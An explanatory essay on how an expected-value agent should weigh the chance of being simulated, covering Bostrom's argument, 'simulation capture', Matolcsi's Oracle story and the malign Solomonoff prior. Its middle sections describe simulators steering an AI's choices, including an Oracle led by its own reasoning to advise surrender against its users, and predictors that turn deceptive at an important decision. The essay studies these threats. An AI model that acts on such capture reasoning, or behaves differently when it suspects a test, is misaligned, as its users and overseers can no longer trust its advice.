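# Simulation Arguments and Expected Value: How an Agent Should Weigh Simulated Stakes

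## Expected value, simulated worlds and the problem of manipulation

A simulation argument is an argument that people, or other thinking agents, may be living in a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation. An agent that finds such an argument persuasive has to decide how far the possibility should affect what it does, which is a question for decision theory, the study of rational choice. This differs from most problems of choice under uncertainty because whoever runs the simulations may know how the agent reasons, and may change what the agent believes about its own situation, and therefore what it does, by running many copies of it.

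Most of the discussion assumes an agent that maximises expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent:

EV(A) = Σ P(o if A) × V(o)

Philosophers often call the same quantity expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but encumbered. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the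 walker should leave it at home. To choose well, an agent therefore needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which outcomes are better and which are likelier. The arguments about simulations depend heavily on this.

The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality and lists four standing challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The first becomes a serious problem when simulators make promises.

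The theory leaves open what the agent values. Writers on simulations usually assume a scope-sensitive agent, for whom twice as much of what it values is about twice as good. Somebody who would pay the same to save one village as to save a thousand is not scope-sensitive. The main claim examined here comes from posts on the forum LessWrong by David Matolcsi, a mathematician by training. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), he assumes that his only goal is the scope-sensitive pursuit of the good, and admits that without this assumption the theory "kind of goes haywire".

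### Beliefs about one's own location

The probabilities in the formula are the agent's credences, or degrees of belief. Some concern what the world is like. Others concern where in the world the agent is, which it may not know even if it knows what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells the philosopher John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to warn the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had known all along that some shopper was making a mess, but not that it was him. David Lewis took the idea further by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is.

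An agent can be in the position of Lewis's gods. It might know exactly how many simulations there are, who runs them and why, and still not know whether it is in one or in base reality, a world that no one is simulating.

Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), imagined a villain who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original. If the same reasoning extends to many duplicates, an agent with S simulated instances and R real ones should have a credence of S / (S + R) that it is in a simulation. Nine simulated instances for every real one would give a credence of 0.9. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) presents this formula as the naive first answer, then tries to improve on it.

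Simulation arguments are about how large S might be. In the best-known one, from 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) puts them roughly as follows: civilisations like ours die out before they can build detailed simulations, advanced civilisations have no interest in simulating their ancestors, or we are living in a simulation. The argument has its critics, but even an agent that only gives the third option substantial credence has a problem.

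### How a simulator could steer a choice

Suppose a simulator in a distant universe cannot send any signal to the agent's own universe, but wants agents of a certain kind to cede something when they face a certain decision. It runs a great many short simulations of such an agent at the moment of decision, and makes ceding turn out well in each one. An agent in base reality who faces the same decision can work out that simulators have a reason to do this, but cannot tell its own situation from the simulated ones. It reasons that simulated agents in its position far outnumber unsimulated ones, concludes that it is almost certainly in a simulation, and cedes. The simulator has then changed events in a universe it cannot reach, using little computation.

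Bostrom called this "anthropic capture"; a plainer name is simulation capture. The idea is older than Bostrom's use of it. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces it to a message Rolf Nelson posted on the SL4 message board in 2007.

To be captured, an agent must believe that it is probably in a simulation and have some idea of what the simulators reward. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) illustrates the second condition by comparing Bostrom with the economist Robin Hanson. Bostrom's captured agent, an AI with modest and easily satisfied goals, behaves in the way it expects its simulators to reward. Hanson advised people who might be in a simulation to live more for today, try to be more entertaining and care less about others. Both cases start from the suspicion of being in a simulation, but they lead to quite different conduct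 because they assume different purposes for the simulation.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives a small formal model of how testing in simulation can affect an agent's behavior outside it. The agent repeatedly chooses between an act the simulator considers good and one it considers bad. The simulator may test it up to n times beforehand, and the agent cannot tell these tests from the real decision, so it must follow the same policy in both. A single bad act during testing ends the game with a fixed payoff, zero by default. An agent that behaves badly one time in ten would pass twenty tests with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The tests therefore screen out badly disposed agents, and they give even an agent whose goals conflict with the simulator's an incentive to behave well most of the time. This simulator has an advantage over one in another universe, because an agent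 that fails its tests never reaches the real decision. The distant simulator cannot withhold anything from the agent in base reality and can influence it only through the agent's uncertainty about whether it is simulated.

Both cases require that the agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers two objections to this assumption. The first is that consciousness may be impossible to simulate, so an agent that can tell whether it is conscious could rule out being simulated. The paper rejects this objection for the AI agents it considers. The second is that a sufficiently capable agent might always be able to detect a simulation by running a randomly chosen experiment. The paper takes this objection seriously but argues that, under certain conditions, a simulator could still produce a convincing imitation. This section keeps the assumption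 because the problem arises only for an agent that cannot check.

If a simulation is faithful, the agent inside it goes through the same reasoning as the agent outside and reaches the same decision. The two are correlated copies, meaning instances of one decision process. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes such a case, a version of Newcomb's problem, the puzzle in which a predictor fills boxes with money according to its forecast of what the player will take. In this version, the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the player's thoughts, so a player who is still deliberating may be either the real participant or the simulated one.

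Decision theorists disagree about how to treat such correlations. Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given the agent's choice, so the choice counts as evidence about what the agent's copies do. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi adds up the consequences of every action logically correlated with his own.

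If a simulator can easily raise an agent's credence that it is in a simulation, can the simulator thereby steer what the agent does in base reality?

### Being tricked and being paid

Someone can steer an agent without harming it by giving it more value than it gives up, as employers do when they pay wages. The agent should worry about manipulation, in which it gives up something it values and gets nothing in return.

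Matolcsi makes much the same distinction. In his story of capture, an Oracle, a machine built to predict observations, makes a forecast that leads its makers to surrender territory to aliens. In a comment on the story, he writes that he does not want to shut out the influence of simulators altogether. He would like to make "reasonable deals where we get our fair share of value" with them, unlike the Oracle, which was "stupidly tricked". His example of a deal in the bamboozling post is an AI that gives up one planet if it turns out to be in base reality and receives ten from the simulators if it turns out to be in a simulation.

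In such an exchange, the instance in base reality loses the planet, and a different instance, inside a simulation, receives the ten. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, can weigh that loss against the gain, but an agent that cares only about "this me" and not about its copies cannot. Matolcsi doubts that such selfishness is coherent once an agent has copies.

In cases between the two, the simulator gives a little back to each of many copies of the agent. Whether the agent has then made a bargain or been tricked depends on how it adds up gains and losses across the places where it might be.

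### The claim under test

Matolcsi holds that simulators can pay an agent who goes by expected value but cannot trick it. He stated this in November 2024, in the discussion below *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024), his post about the Oracle. He begins with a concession. Even if there were an objective fact about how much weight each world and each moment deserves, an agent's credences about its own location would still be "hackable by simulations", and it should not base decisions on them alone. Expected values, he says, are not hackable in the same way, and he gives three cases:

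1. If simulators recreate the agent in a tiny simulation, the agent does not care about what happens there.
2. If they recreate it in a big simulation, it does care.
3. If they promise it things in the world outside the simulation, it cares about those too.

The second and third cases are, in his words, "not hacking your decision making, but a fair deal", and the agent should let them influence its decisions.

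The agent is still not immune to simulators. They can change what it does, and Matolcsi thinks they should be able to, provided they offer something worth having. But expected value is calculated from the agent's credences, so it is not obvious how it can be safe from manipulation if the credences are not. The reader to whom Matolcsi was replying had raised a version of this worry, objecting that nobody can calculate the impact of a choice without some prior weighting of worlds, and that this weighting is the source of the problem. The word "tiny" is also open to question, since an agent may be able to ignore one tiny simulation, but a million of them might together be significant. And "fair" is a stronger word than the theory supports, because an agent that maximises expected value will accept any offer that leaves it slightly better off than refusing would, including one that gives the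 simulator nearly all the gain.

Matolcsi is unsure how much of the background story is true. He finds the standard simulation argument "pretty strong", has low confidence that most simulations containing an Oracle would exist to influence it, and calls the whole thing mostly a fun thought experiment. Those doubts concern how often an agent would face the problem. The claim about expected value is conditional, so one can test it on an invented case.

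### The case of the estate

An agent must decide whether to keep an estate or give it up. In base reality, the estate is worth 10¹² units of whatever the agent values. For each instance of the agent in base reality, a simulator runs 10⁶ copies that face what looks like the same decision. Keeping a simulated estate gains nothing, but the simulator rewards giving it up with 1 unit.

| Where the agent is | Instances | Value of keeping | Value of ceding |
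|---|---|---|---|
| Base reality | 1 | 10¹² | 0 |
| Simulation | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |

The agent knows all of this except which instance it is. It is scope-sensitive and values a unit inside a simulation the same as a unit outside. Its instances are correlated copies, so they all keep or all cede. By the counting formula, its credence that it is in a simulation is 1,000,000 / 1,000,001, or about 0.999999.

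Ceding will probably turn out better for the instance now deciding, at odds of a million to one. But if the agent cedes for that reason, the instance in base reality hands over the whole estate and receives nothing. The agent needs a rule for weighing the very high probability that ceding is better against the much larger stakes in base reality.

The following sections change one feature of the case at a time. They begin with the figure of 0.999999, which depends on the counting rule and on who is likely to be running simulations, and then consider how much a choice inside a simulation controls. Next, the simulator offers a reward in its own world, makes a threat, or meets a rival who wants the estate kept. Then it promises so much that even a tiny probability of the promise being true seems to outweigh the estate. In the last variation, the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many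 instances of the agent both inside and outside simulations, so the ratio of a million to one no longer has a clear meaning.

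## Estimating the chance of being simulated

The agent in the estate case knows how many copies of it exist. A real agent would have to estimate the number from what it knows about physics, computers and the likely behaviour of more advanced civilisations. A simulator in another universe can raise the agent's credence that it is simulated only if the agent can work out that such simulators probably exist.

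### Bostrom's fraction

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from the computing power that a technologically mature civilisation would have. He estimates that simulating every mind in human history would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. Nearly all of these would be used to simulate brains, because the surroundings need only enough detail to stop anyone inside from noticing a fault. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could simulate all of human history with less than a millionth of the operations it performs in one second.

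Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach maturity, N the average number of these "ancestor-simulations" that a mature civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it matures. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

f_sim = (f_P × N × H) / (f_P × N × H + H)

H cancels, so f_sim depends only on f_P × N. Bostrom writes N as the product of f_I, the share of mature civilisations interested in running such simulations, and N_I, the average number that the interested ones run. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand matures, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations. Then f_P × N is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁹ = 1,000, and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Since N_I could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three alternatives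 holds: f_P is very close to zero, f_I is very close to zero, or f_sim is very close to 1. He suggests dividing one's credence roughly evenly among them, which makes the chance of being in a simulation about a third.

Under Bostrom's "bland indifference principle", an agent's credence that it is simulated should equal the fraction of observers who are simulated, provided it has no information about whether it is one of them. The principle covers people whose lives differ, not only exact duplicates like those in Elga's Dr. Evil argument. Bostrom gives the example of a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. If x% of the population carry it, someone who has never had a genetic test should be x% confident of carrying it, however much carriers differ from everyone else in other ways.

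### Does anyone in a simulation share the agent's evidence?

Several philosophers have objected to this step. Someone who accepts the ordinary scientific story starts with what she can see, such as the books on her shelf, and builds a picture of the world that extends to her town, her planet, and perhaps a future civilisation that simulates the twenty-first century. By then, nobody will remember which books she owned. So on her picture, no simulated person sees exactly those books, and since she does see them, she must be one of the original, unsimulated people.

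A more extreme case makes this argument harder to dismiss. If a reliable world government decreed that all future simulations would contain only squid-like people with tentacles, somebody with hands would seem to have excellent grounds for thinking that she is not in one of them. The books play the same part in the reasoning as the hands, though the case is less extreme. Bostrom's principle applies when the agent has no relevant information, and it is not obvious why the hands should count as information if the books do not.

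The simulation argument can survive this objection if it starts from what was reasonable to believe before seeing anything. Consider worlds that contain one original twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, where someone sees this particular bookshelf. The books are no more likely to be in the original than in any one of the simulations, so the ten possible arrangements should have equal prior probability. Seeing the books does not favour any arrangement, because someone sees them in all ten. The arrangement with the shelf in base reality can therefore have at most a tenth of the credence given to worlds of this kind. Anyone who gives it 5% must give the other nine 45% between them.

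The repaired argument reaches something close to Bostrom's conclusion on a different basis. The original was meant to show that a person who accepts the standard story cannot tell where she is in it. The repaired version shows that she should also have been taking seriously other stories with the same structure. How much credence these deserve depends on her priors and on which worlds count as having the same structure. That is a matter of judgement, and some cases are easier to agree on than others.

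A simulator trying to capture the decision-maker would try to avoid the difficulty by reproducing the decision-maker's evidence exactly. But a simulator that has never observed the decision-maker can only do this by simulating a great many possible decision-makers, and a run that gets the bookshelf wrong leaves the agent with a clue. The million copies in the estate case include only the runs that got every detail right.

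### From a one-in-a-billion chance to near-certainty

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi reaches a higher estimate than Bostrom's by comparing energy use. Humanity seems to be living in the millennium in which a species either spreads to many planets or dies out. Biological minds at that stage of their history only ever use a minute part of the universe's usable energy, while a mature civilisation could harvest a large part of it. So he says that even a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating minds at that stage would make the simulated instances vastly outweigh the real ones.

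A rough calculation for our own species supports him. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, and the Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶, so human brains use about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's power. Over one millennium, they use about 4 × 10⁻²³ of the Sun's total output during a ten-billion-year lifetime. A billionth of a billionth of that output, or 10⁻¹⁸, is 25,000 times as much. The comparison favours real minds by supposing that every star has a civilisation like ours at some point, but it also assumes that a simulated mind needs no more energy than a biological one.

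A "one-in-a-billion chance" can mean two things here. If there are a great many mature civilisations and one in a billion of them runs these simulations, then simulated minds outnumber the others by 25,000 to 1. But it could also mean there is one chance in a billion that mature civilisations run these simulations at all, and otherwise none ever does. In that case there are almost certainly no simulations. The expected number of simulated minds is still huge, but an agent needs a further rule to get from a large expected number to a high credence that it is simulated.

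The self-indication assumption is one such rule, and it tells an agent to weight each possible world by the number of observers it contains in the agent's position. Under this rule, the odds of being in a simulation are again about 25,000 to 1. An agent that does not adjust for the number of observers keeps its estimate at about one in a billion. Matolcsi is reluctant to take sides in the dispute over such rules, though he thinks this one is "generally closer to the mark" than its main rival.

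The assumption has a serious drawback. Suppose someone's science shows that simulations would take an impossible amount of computing power, and she can see an asteroid coming that will kill everyone who might have built one. She can still imagine a vast civilisation that simulates trillions of people with exactly the same evidence. Unless she began by thinking that world trillions of times less likely than the one she appears to live in, the assumption makes her confident that she is in a simulation. The evidence about brains and computers that Bostrom started from would then hardly matter. His own argument avoids this problem because his principle applies only once the fraction of simulated observers is given, and never compares worlds with different numbers of people.

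### Short simulations of a single mind

Bostrom notes that a simulation could cover only one person's life, with everyone else a "shadow-person" modelled only well enough to be convincing. He points out that most simulated people would be in single-person simulations only if there were about 100 billion of these for every ancestor-simulation.

They may still matter, because 100 billion is also his figure for the number of humans in an ancestor-simulation. If nearly all the computation goes into the brains, and the shadow-people need very little (he is unsure about this), then 100 billion simulations of one life take about as much computation as one simulation of everybody. Simulators who divided their computing power equally between the two kinds would put about half of all simulated people in each. A simulator interested in a single decision also does not need to run the rest of the life.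 Fifty years contain about 438,000 hours, so with the computation needed for one fifty-year life, it could run the hour around the decision more than 400,000 times.

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, Matolcsi assumes that simulators divide their computing power about equally between full-Earth simulations and what he calls solipsist ones, which contain only one person or a few. He argues that a person's credence should depend on what the person is doing. Suppose, for example, that thinking about simulations takes up a millionth of human moments on a simulated Earth, but a hundredth of the moments in solipsist simulations, because simulators want to know how young civilisations reason about the subject. Then anyone thinking about simulations is 10,000 times more likely to be in a solipsist simulation than in a full-Earth one. Someone lounging on a beach has no such reason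 for suspicion, and Matolcsi puts his credence in a solipsist simulation below a half when he is there. While writing the post, he thought that he was probably in a short branch copied from a larger simulation, and that the simulators would end the branch when he finished.

Bostrom's principle allows an agent's estimate of the chance that it is simulated to change with what it is doing, odd as that is. The principle requires indifference only where the agent has no relevant information, and its current activity may be relevant. This is unwelcome for an agent worried about capture, because simulators who want influence will concentrate on important decisions. The agent will therefore be most confident that it is in a simulation when its choice would matter most if it were not.

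### The Oracle

Matolcsi's story of the Oracle shows what effect a high credence of this kind could have. Humans have built the Oracle, a superintelligence that always tries to predict honestly, and a neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory from them. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

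By any normal calculation, the humans would win the war, and the aliens' demands are costly and unjust, so war looks likelier to satisfy the President. But the Oracle goes on to reason as follows:

1. Short simulations of an Oracle facing a momentous question are cheap, so for each real occasion of this kind there may be millions of simulated ones. The Oracle is probably in a simulation, and probably in one that contains nothing but itself and its observations.
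2. An obvious motive for running such simulations is to influence real Oracles that reason in this way.
3. Human values seem unusual compared with those that evolve elsewhere, and the aliens' values seem more common. The simulators are therefore more likely to favour the aliens.
4. Simulators who favour the aliens will show a disapproving President to any simulated Oracle that recommends war, and an approving one to any that recommends concession.

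The Oracle reports that concession is likelier to end in approval, and the humans hand over the territory.

Suppose, using invented figures, that in base reality the President would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of concession with probability 0.2, that the simulators reverse this by always showing approval after concession and never after war, and that the Oracle's credence in being simulated is 0.99. Its forecast of approval is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.009 after war and 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.992 after concession. The facts about the war have almost no effect on the answer. With the same approval probabilities, any credence above about 0.41 would tip the recommendation towards concession.

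One reader said the Oracle makes an elementary error in believing it is in a simulation. Matolcsi disagrees. He thinks the Oracle probably is in one, since most beings like it are, and that it honestly reports what it expects to observe. He blames two flaws in the arrangement between the Oracle and its users.

The Oracle and the humans have different credences, and each may be right from its own position. In the story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate the life of a destitute farmer in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed beyond the one sentence it has heard from him. A farmer who does exist has his own experience as evidence against being in an Oracle-only simulation, but he cannot pass that evidence on to the Oracle.

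The other fault, which Matolcsi considers more important, is that the humans asked the Oracle how likely each policy was to earn approval, although they cared about each policy's expected value, which also depends on how much is at stake in each place they might be. This fault would remain even if the Oracle took it for granted that the humans exist. Many of the most important decisions will probably be made before humanity spreads far into space, and simulating everyone on Earth takes few resources compared with what influence over the whole future of a universe is worth. The humans and the Oracle might therefore agree that they are all probably in a simulation. The Oracle would still recommend concession, because it was asked only about the likelihood of approval.

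### What do the simulators want?

The third step of the Oracle's reasoning, about the simulators' values, is the easiest to doubt. In the discussion below the post, one critic argued that even unlimited computing power would not reveal those values. Almost any goal gives a civilisation a reason to acquire more resources and computers, so the existence of simulations is equally good evidence for nearly every set of values. Another critic suggested that people in a future where the humans had won might just as easily be running the simulation, to try to undo the aliens' influence. If every aim is as likely as its opposite, the agent has no reason to act differently.

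Matolcsi accepts that this part of the story is speculative, but he expects that a superintelligence able to run simulations would learn something about the distribution of simulators' values, and he thinks this would be enough. The figures above support his view. Suppose the Oracle thinks that only 51% of the simulators favour the aliens, while 49% favour the humans and reward war instead. Its forecast of approval is then about 0.494 after war and 0.507 after concession, so it still recommends surrender. When an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, a slight lean among the simulators outweighs strong evidence about the war itself. The ordinary facts would decide the matter if the simulators' preferences cancelled out exactly, but that is unlikely.

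His other reply does not depend on guessing any simulator's values. He says that simulators, whatever they want, share an interest in the agent handing power to an AI that estimates the distribution of their values as well as it can and then serves those values. Total ignorance of their aims would therefore not protect the agent, because handing over power is more likely to please them than refusing to.

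This reply is strong against the claim that every action and its opposite are equally likely to bring a reward, but it goes too far in referring to "all possible simulators." A simulator whose values closely resemble those of the people now in charge would lose by the transfer, since its values would go from governing everything to receiving a small share. Such simulators may be rare, but the claim is then about what most simulators want, which again depends on some knowledge of their values. Even simulators with an interest in the transfer might not spend resources on simulations to bring it about. Simulators with competing aims may also bargain or work against one another, a problem discussed below under rival simulators.

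### The malign-prior argument

Matolcsi presents the Oracle story as a simpler and more general form of an older argument about prediction. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made that argument in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets it out in more detail, with objections and replies.

The Solomonoff prior is an idealised starting point for predicting any sequence of data. It gives every n-bit computer program that could have produced the data a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of those that print 01011.

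A program's weight depends only on its length, not on how long it takes to run, so a program that simulates an entire universe from simple laws may have more weight than one that describes a single room in detail. Xu's example is predicting what a particular person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and copies its output from them. If that other universe has simple enough laws, the fourth program could be among the shortest. The inhabitants might then predict accurately for a long time, and make a false prediction when somebody was relying on the prior for an important decision.

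Xu argues that a program can predict well and then turn deceptive without containing an extra instruction to change its behaviour. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the universe's inhabitants think of the deception themselves. He guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with such inhabitants, which is little compared with the roughly one million bytes of observations that single out one important decision.

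In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist raises a more basic difficulty. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so beings in a computable universe cannot simulate the people who use it. The manipulation works only if understanding those people well enough to control them takes far less computing power than using the prior. A reply to nostalgebraist argues that such gaps are common, since different algorithms often solve the same problem using very different amounts of computing power. That makes the manipulation possible in principle, but it does not show that anyone could predict the users accurately enough to benefit.

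Matolcsi thinks that the argument depends little on the Solomonoff prior. In his version, the simulations outweigh base reality because the simulators run many of them. In Christiano's version, one simulation might be enough if the simulators place it where a short program can pick it out. Its location matters only if places are weighted by their description length, one of the weightings discussed later for infinite universes. A reviewer writing below Xu's article also concludes that the danger does not depend on this particular prior. The reviewer thinks the danger applies to any reasoner that prefers simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations rather than the world at large, and is intelligent enough to work out what kinds of civilisation exist elsewhere.

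Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's malign prior argument altogether. He thought that if the best possible way of forming beliefs leads to the conclusion that simulators may interfere, then everyone should take that possibility seriously, and there is no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why he no longer finds this sufficient. The Solomonoff prior ignores the fact that any predictor is part of the world it predicts. It allows for observations from anywhere, including the middle of a star or a cloud of dust. A program that describes our universe must therefore use many bits to specify one set of sensors on one inhabited planet. A program that describes a universe full of simulators needs fewer bits for this step, because simulators interested in influence would only simulate decision-makers. The prior may favour the simulators for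 this reason alone, an advantage that seems inappropriate to Wyeth.

He also discusses a version by Wei Dai that is closer to Matolcsi's. Suppose the predictor's universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws but different starting conditions. A program for the real predictor then needs the laws, the starting conditions of the predictor's universe and a pointer to the predictor. A program for a simulated predictor needs the same laws, the starting conditions of the simulators' universe and a pointer to the simulation. If the two programs are about the same length, each simulation carries about as much weight as the original, and a trillion simulations together far outweigh it. As time passes without interference, the simulators can stop their old runs and start new ones from the point the real predictor has reached, so the simulations can continue to outweigh the original. Wyeth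 replies that the moments at which the simulators might intervene must be simple to describe, and that such moments become rarer over time. The predictor should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of that kind, although the possibility could influence it for many years.

Wyeth lists many requirements for the argument to work. The simulators' universe must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care very much about influencing universes they cannot reach. The predictor must be able to reason about them. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

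If Wyeth is right, part of the Oracle's credence comes from a defect in the prior, and a better prior would lower it. But a better prior would not help in the case Matolcsi describes, in which the simulations exist, the count is correct, and the agent is steered by a justified belief.

### Asking only about base reality

One reader of Matolcsi's post proposed that the Oracle's makers design it to give them accurate answers in base reality and to be indifferent to how well it predicts inside simulations. With the figures used earlier, it would forecast approval at 0.9 after war and 0.2 after concession, and recommend war. It could still believe that it was almost certainly in a simulation, but that belief would no longer affect its answer. Matolcsi treats everyday questions similarly. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he writes that when he gives a probability for rain or hyperinflation,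 he silently assumes that we do not live in a simulation.

This is a good repair for a machine that only answers questions, if someone can build it. Training on past data would not be enough, because a machine that predicts its own future observations and one that predicts events in base reality would give the same answers and get the same scores throughout training, as long as no simulator interfered. The makers would have to build the difference into the design. Matolcsi grants that training would not produce the Oracle of his story anyway.

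The proposal is too blunt a rule for an agent that makes its own choices, because it gives no weight to any simulation, whether it lasts a minute or contains billions of people whose lives depend on what the agent does. Matolcsi points out that humans want things to go well for them even if they are in a simulation, and a detailed simulated Earth would have farmers in it too. An agent that values such lives has to give some weight to the simulations that contain them, without letting the number of trivial simulations determine its choices.

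## Weighing small simulations by what a choice controls in them

An agent can take account of every simulation it might be in without letting the trivial ones decide for it. To do so, it multiplies the weight of each place where it might be by how much its choice controls there, which is what stake weighting means. The steps below extend a procedure that Matolcsi described to a reader of *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* to an agent that is also unsure what the world is like:

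1. List the ways the world might be and give each a probability.
2. In each of these worlds, find all the agent's correlated copies, simulated or not.
3. For each copy, estimate how much better or worse things would go if it chose one option instead of the other.
4. Add up these differences within each world, multiply each total by that world's probability, and add the results.

Tomasik (2016) notes in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that a copy can live in quite different surroundings, as long as it has the same sensory input and behaviour for a while. Matolcsi also counts looser correlations but warns that people tend to overestimate them. For example, someone who votes only because similar voters will reason the same way is correlated with the few people who think about voting in those terms, and hardly at all with other voters.

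In the estate case, the agent knows what the world is like, so it needs to calculate only one total. Ceding the estate gains 1 unit in each of a million simulations, or 10⁶ units, and loses 10¹² units in base reality. The agent should therefore keep the estate, even though it is 99.9999% confident that it is in a simulation, where keeping the estate gains nothing.

The agent can reach the same answer by considering only the instance that is now deciding. That instance has one chance in 1,000,001 of being in base reality, so keeping has an expected value of 10¹² / 1,000,001, or about 999,999, while ceding has an expected value of about 0.999999. Keeping is again a million times better. But the agent must not mix the two methods. Its credence that it is in a simulation already reflects the million copies, so multiplying that credence by the million units the copies would gain together counts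 them twice. Keeping and ceding would then have the same expected value, 10¹² / 1,000,001, and with one more copy, the agent would give the estate away.

### How much small simulations can add up to

Let N be the number of simulated copies for each instance in base reality, s the amount that each copy gains by ceding, and B the value of the real estate. The agent should cede when

N × s > B

Since the odds of being in a simulation are N to 1, this is the same as saying that those odds must be greater than B / s, the ratio between the stakes in the two places. With a reward of 1 unit and an estate worth 10¹², the simulator needs more than a trillion copies. The agent's credence that it is in a simulation tells it very little unless it also knows the stakes:

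| Copies per real instance | Gain per copy | Credence of being simulated | Total gain from ceding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.999999 | 10⁶ | Keep |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.999999 | 2 × 10¹² | Cede |
| 9 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 | 1.8 × 10¹² | Cede |
| 2 × 10¹² | 1 | Almost 1 | 2 × 10¹² | Cede |

Matolcsi's remark that an agent does not care about a tiny simulation therefore stops being true when there are enough of them. In the last row, the agent gives up the estate for simulations that each have almost nothing at stake.

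This weakens his wider claim less than it might seem to. Capture seemed to take few resources because a simulator could raise an agent's credence that it is simulated with very short simulations. Under stake weighting, the simulator also has to put more value at stake than the agent would lose, and it cannot reduce that total by dividing it among more simulations. The million copies in the original case make the agent almost certain that it is in a simulation, but they offer a millionth of the value needed to change its mind. However, the simulator has to match the value to the agent, not spend a matching amount of resources. If it can produce what the agent values with very few resources, it can still gain the estate with few resources.

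The stakes also include the lives of other people in the simulation, which count as much as lives outside. If a choice makes 8 billion simulated lives one unit better each, 125 such simulations match an estate worth 10¹² units. Base reality can outweigh them only because a choice there may affect far more lives. Tomasik cites an estimate by Bostrom that Earth's future might include 10⁵² people. If one unit is at stake for each of them, matching that total would take about 10⁴² simulated Earths.

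Finally, the number of copies may be uncertain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator runs 10¹⁵ copies, each of which gains 1 unit by ceding, and a 99% chance that there are no simulations. Ceding then gains 0.01 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹³ units in expectation and loses 10¹², so the agent should cede. In the four steps, the agent starts from the 1% chance that the simulator exists and counts the copies separately. It never needs the probability that it is in a simulation, so it doesn't have to settle the dispute over the self-indication assumption. This helps explain why Matolcsi is reluctant to take sides.

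### Betting odds and credences

A bet is a good guide to someone's beliefs only if the winnings are worth the same in either outcome. While writing his post, Matolcsi thought he was probably in a short simulation, and he gave a decent chance to seeing a message of thanks in the sky just before it ended. Yet he says he would have turned down a $100 bet on the message if a friend had offered it. If the message appeared, he would have no time to spend his winnings. In a small simulation that continued, he could use the money only to influence a small game. On a fully simulated Earth, he could use it to help people, and in base reality he could spend it on reducing the risk of human extinction, which might affect the whole future.

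Suppose he thinks the message has an even chance of appearing, and that a dollar is worth a thousandth as much to him if it does. An even-money bet of $100 that it will appear then has an expected gain of 0.5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.05 and an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50. He should want odds of 1,000 to 1 before betting on the message, even though he thinks it is as likely as not to appear. Anyone who inferred his credence from his bets would put it at 1 in 1,001.

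The same thing happens without simulations. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi considers using bets to test whether someone puts the chance of hyperinflation above 10%. The person could be offered a choice between ten dollars if there is hyperinflation and one dollar if there is not. But ten dollars will buy very little during hyperinflation, so someone who thinks it quite likely may still prefer the single dollar.

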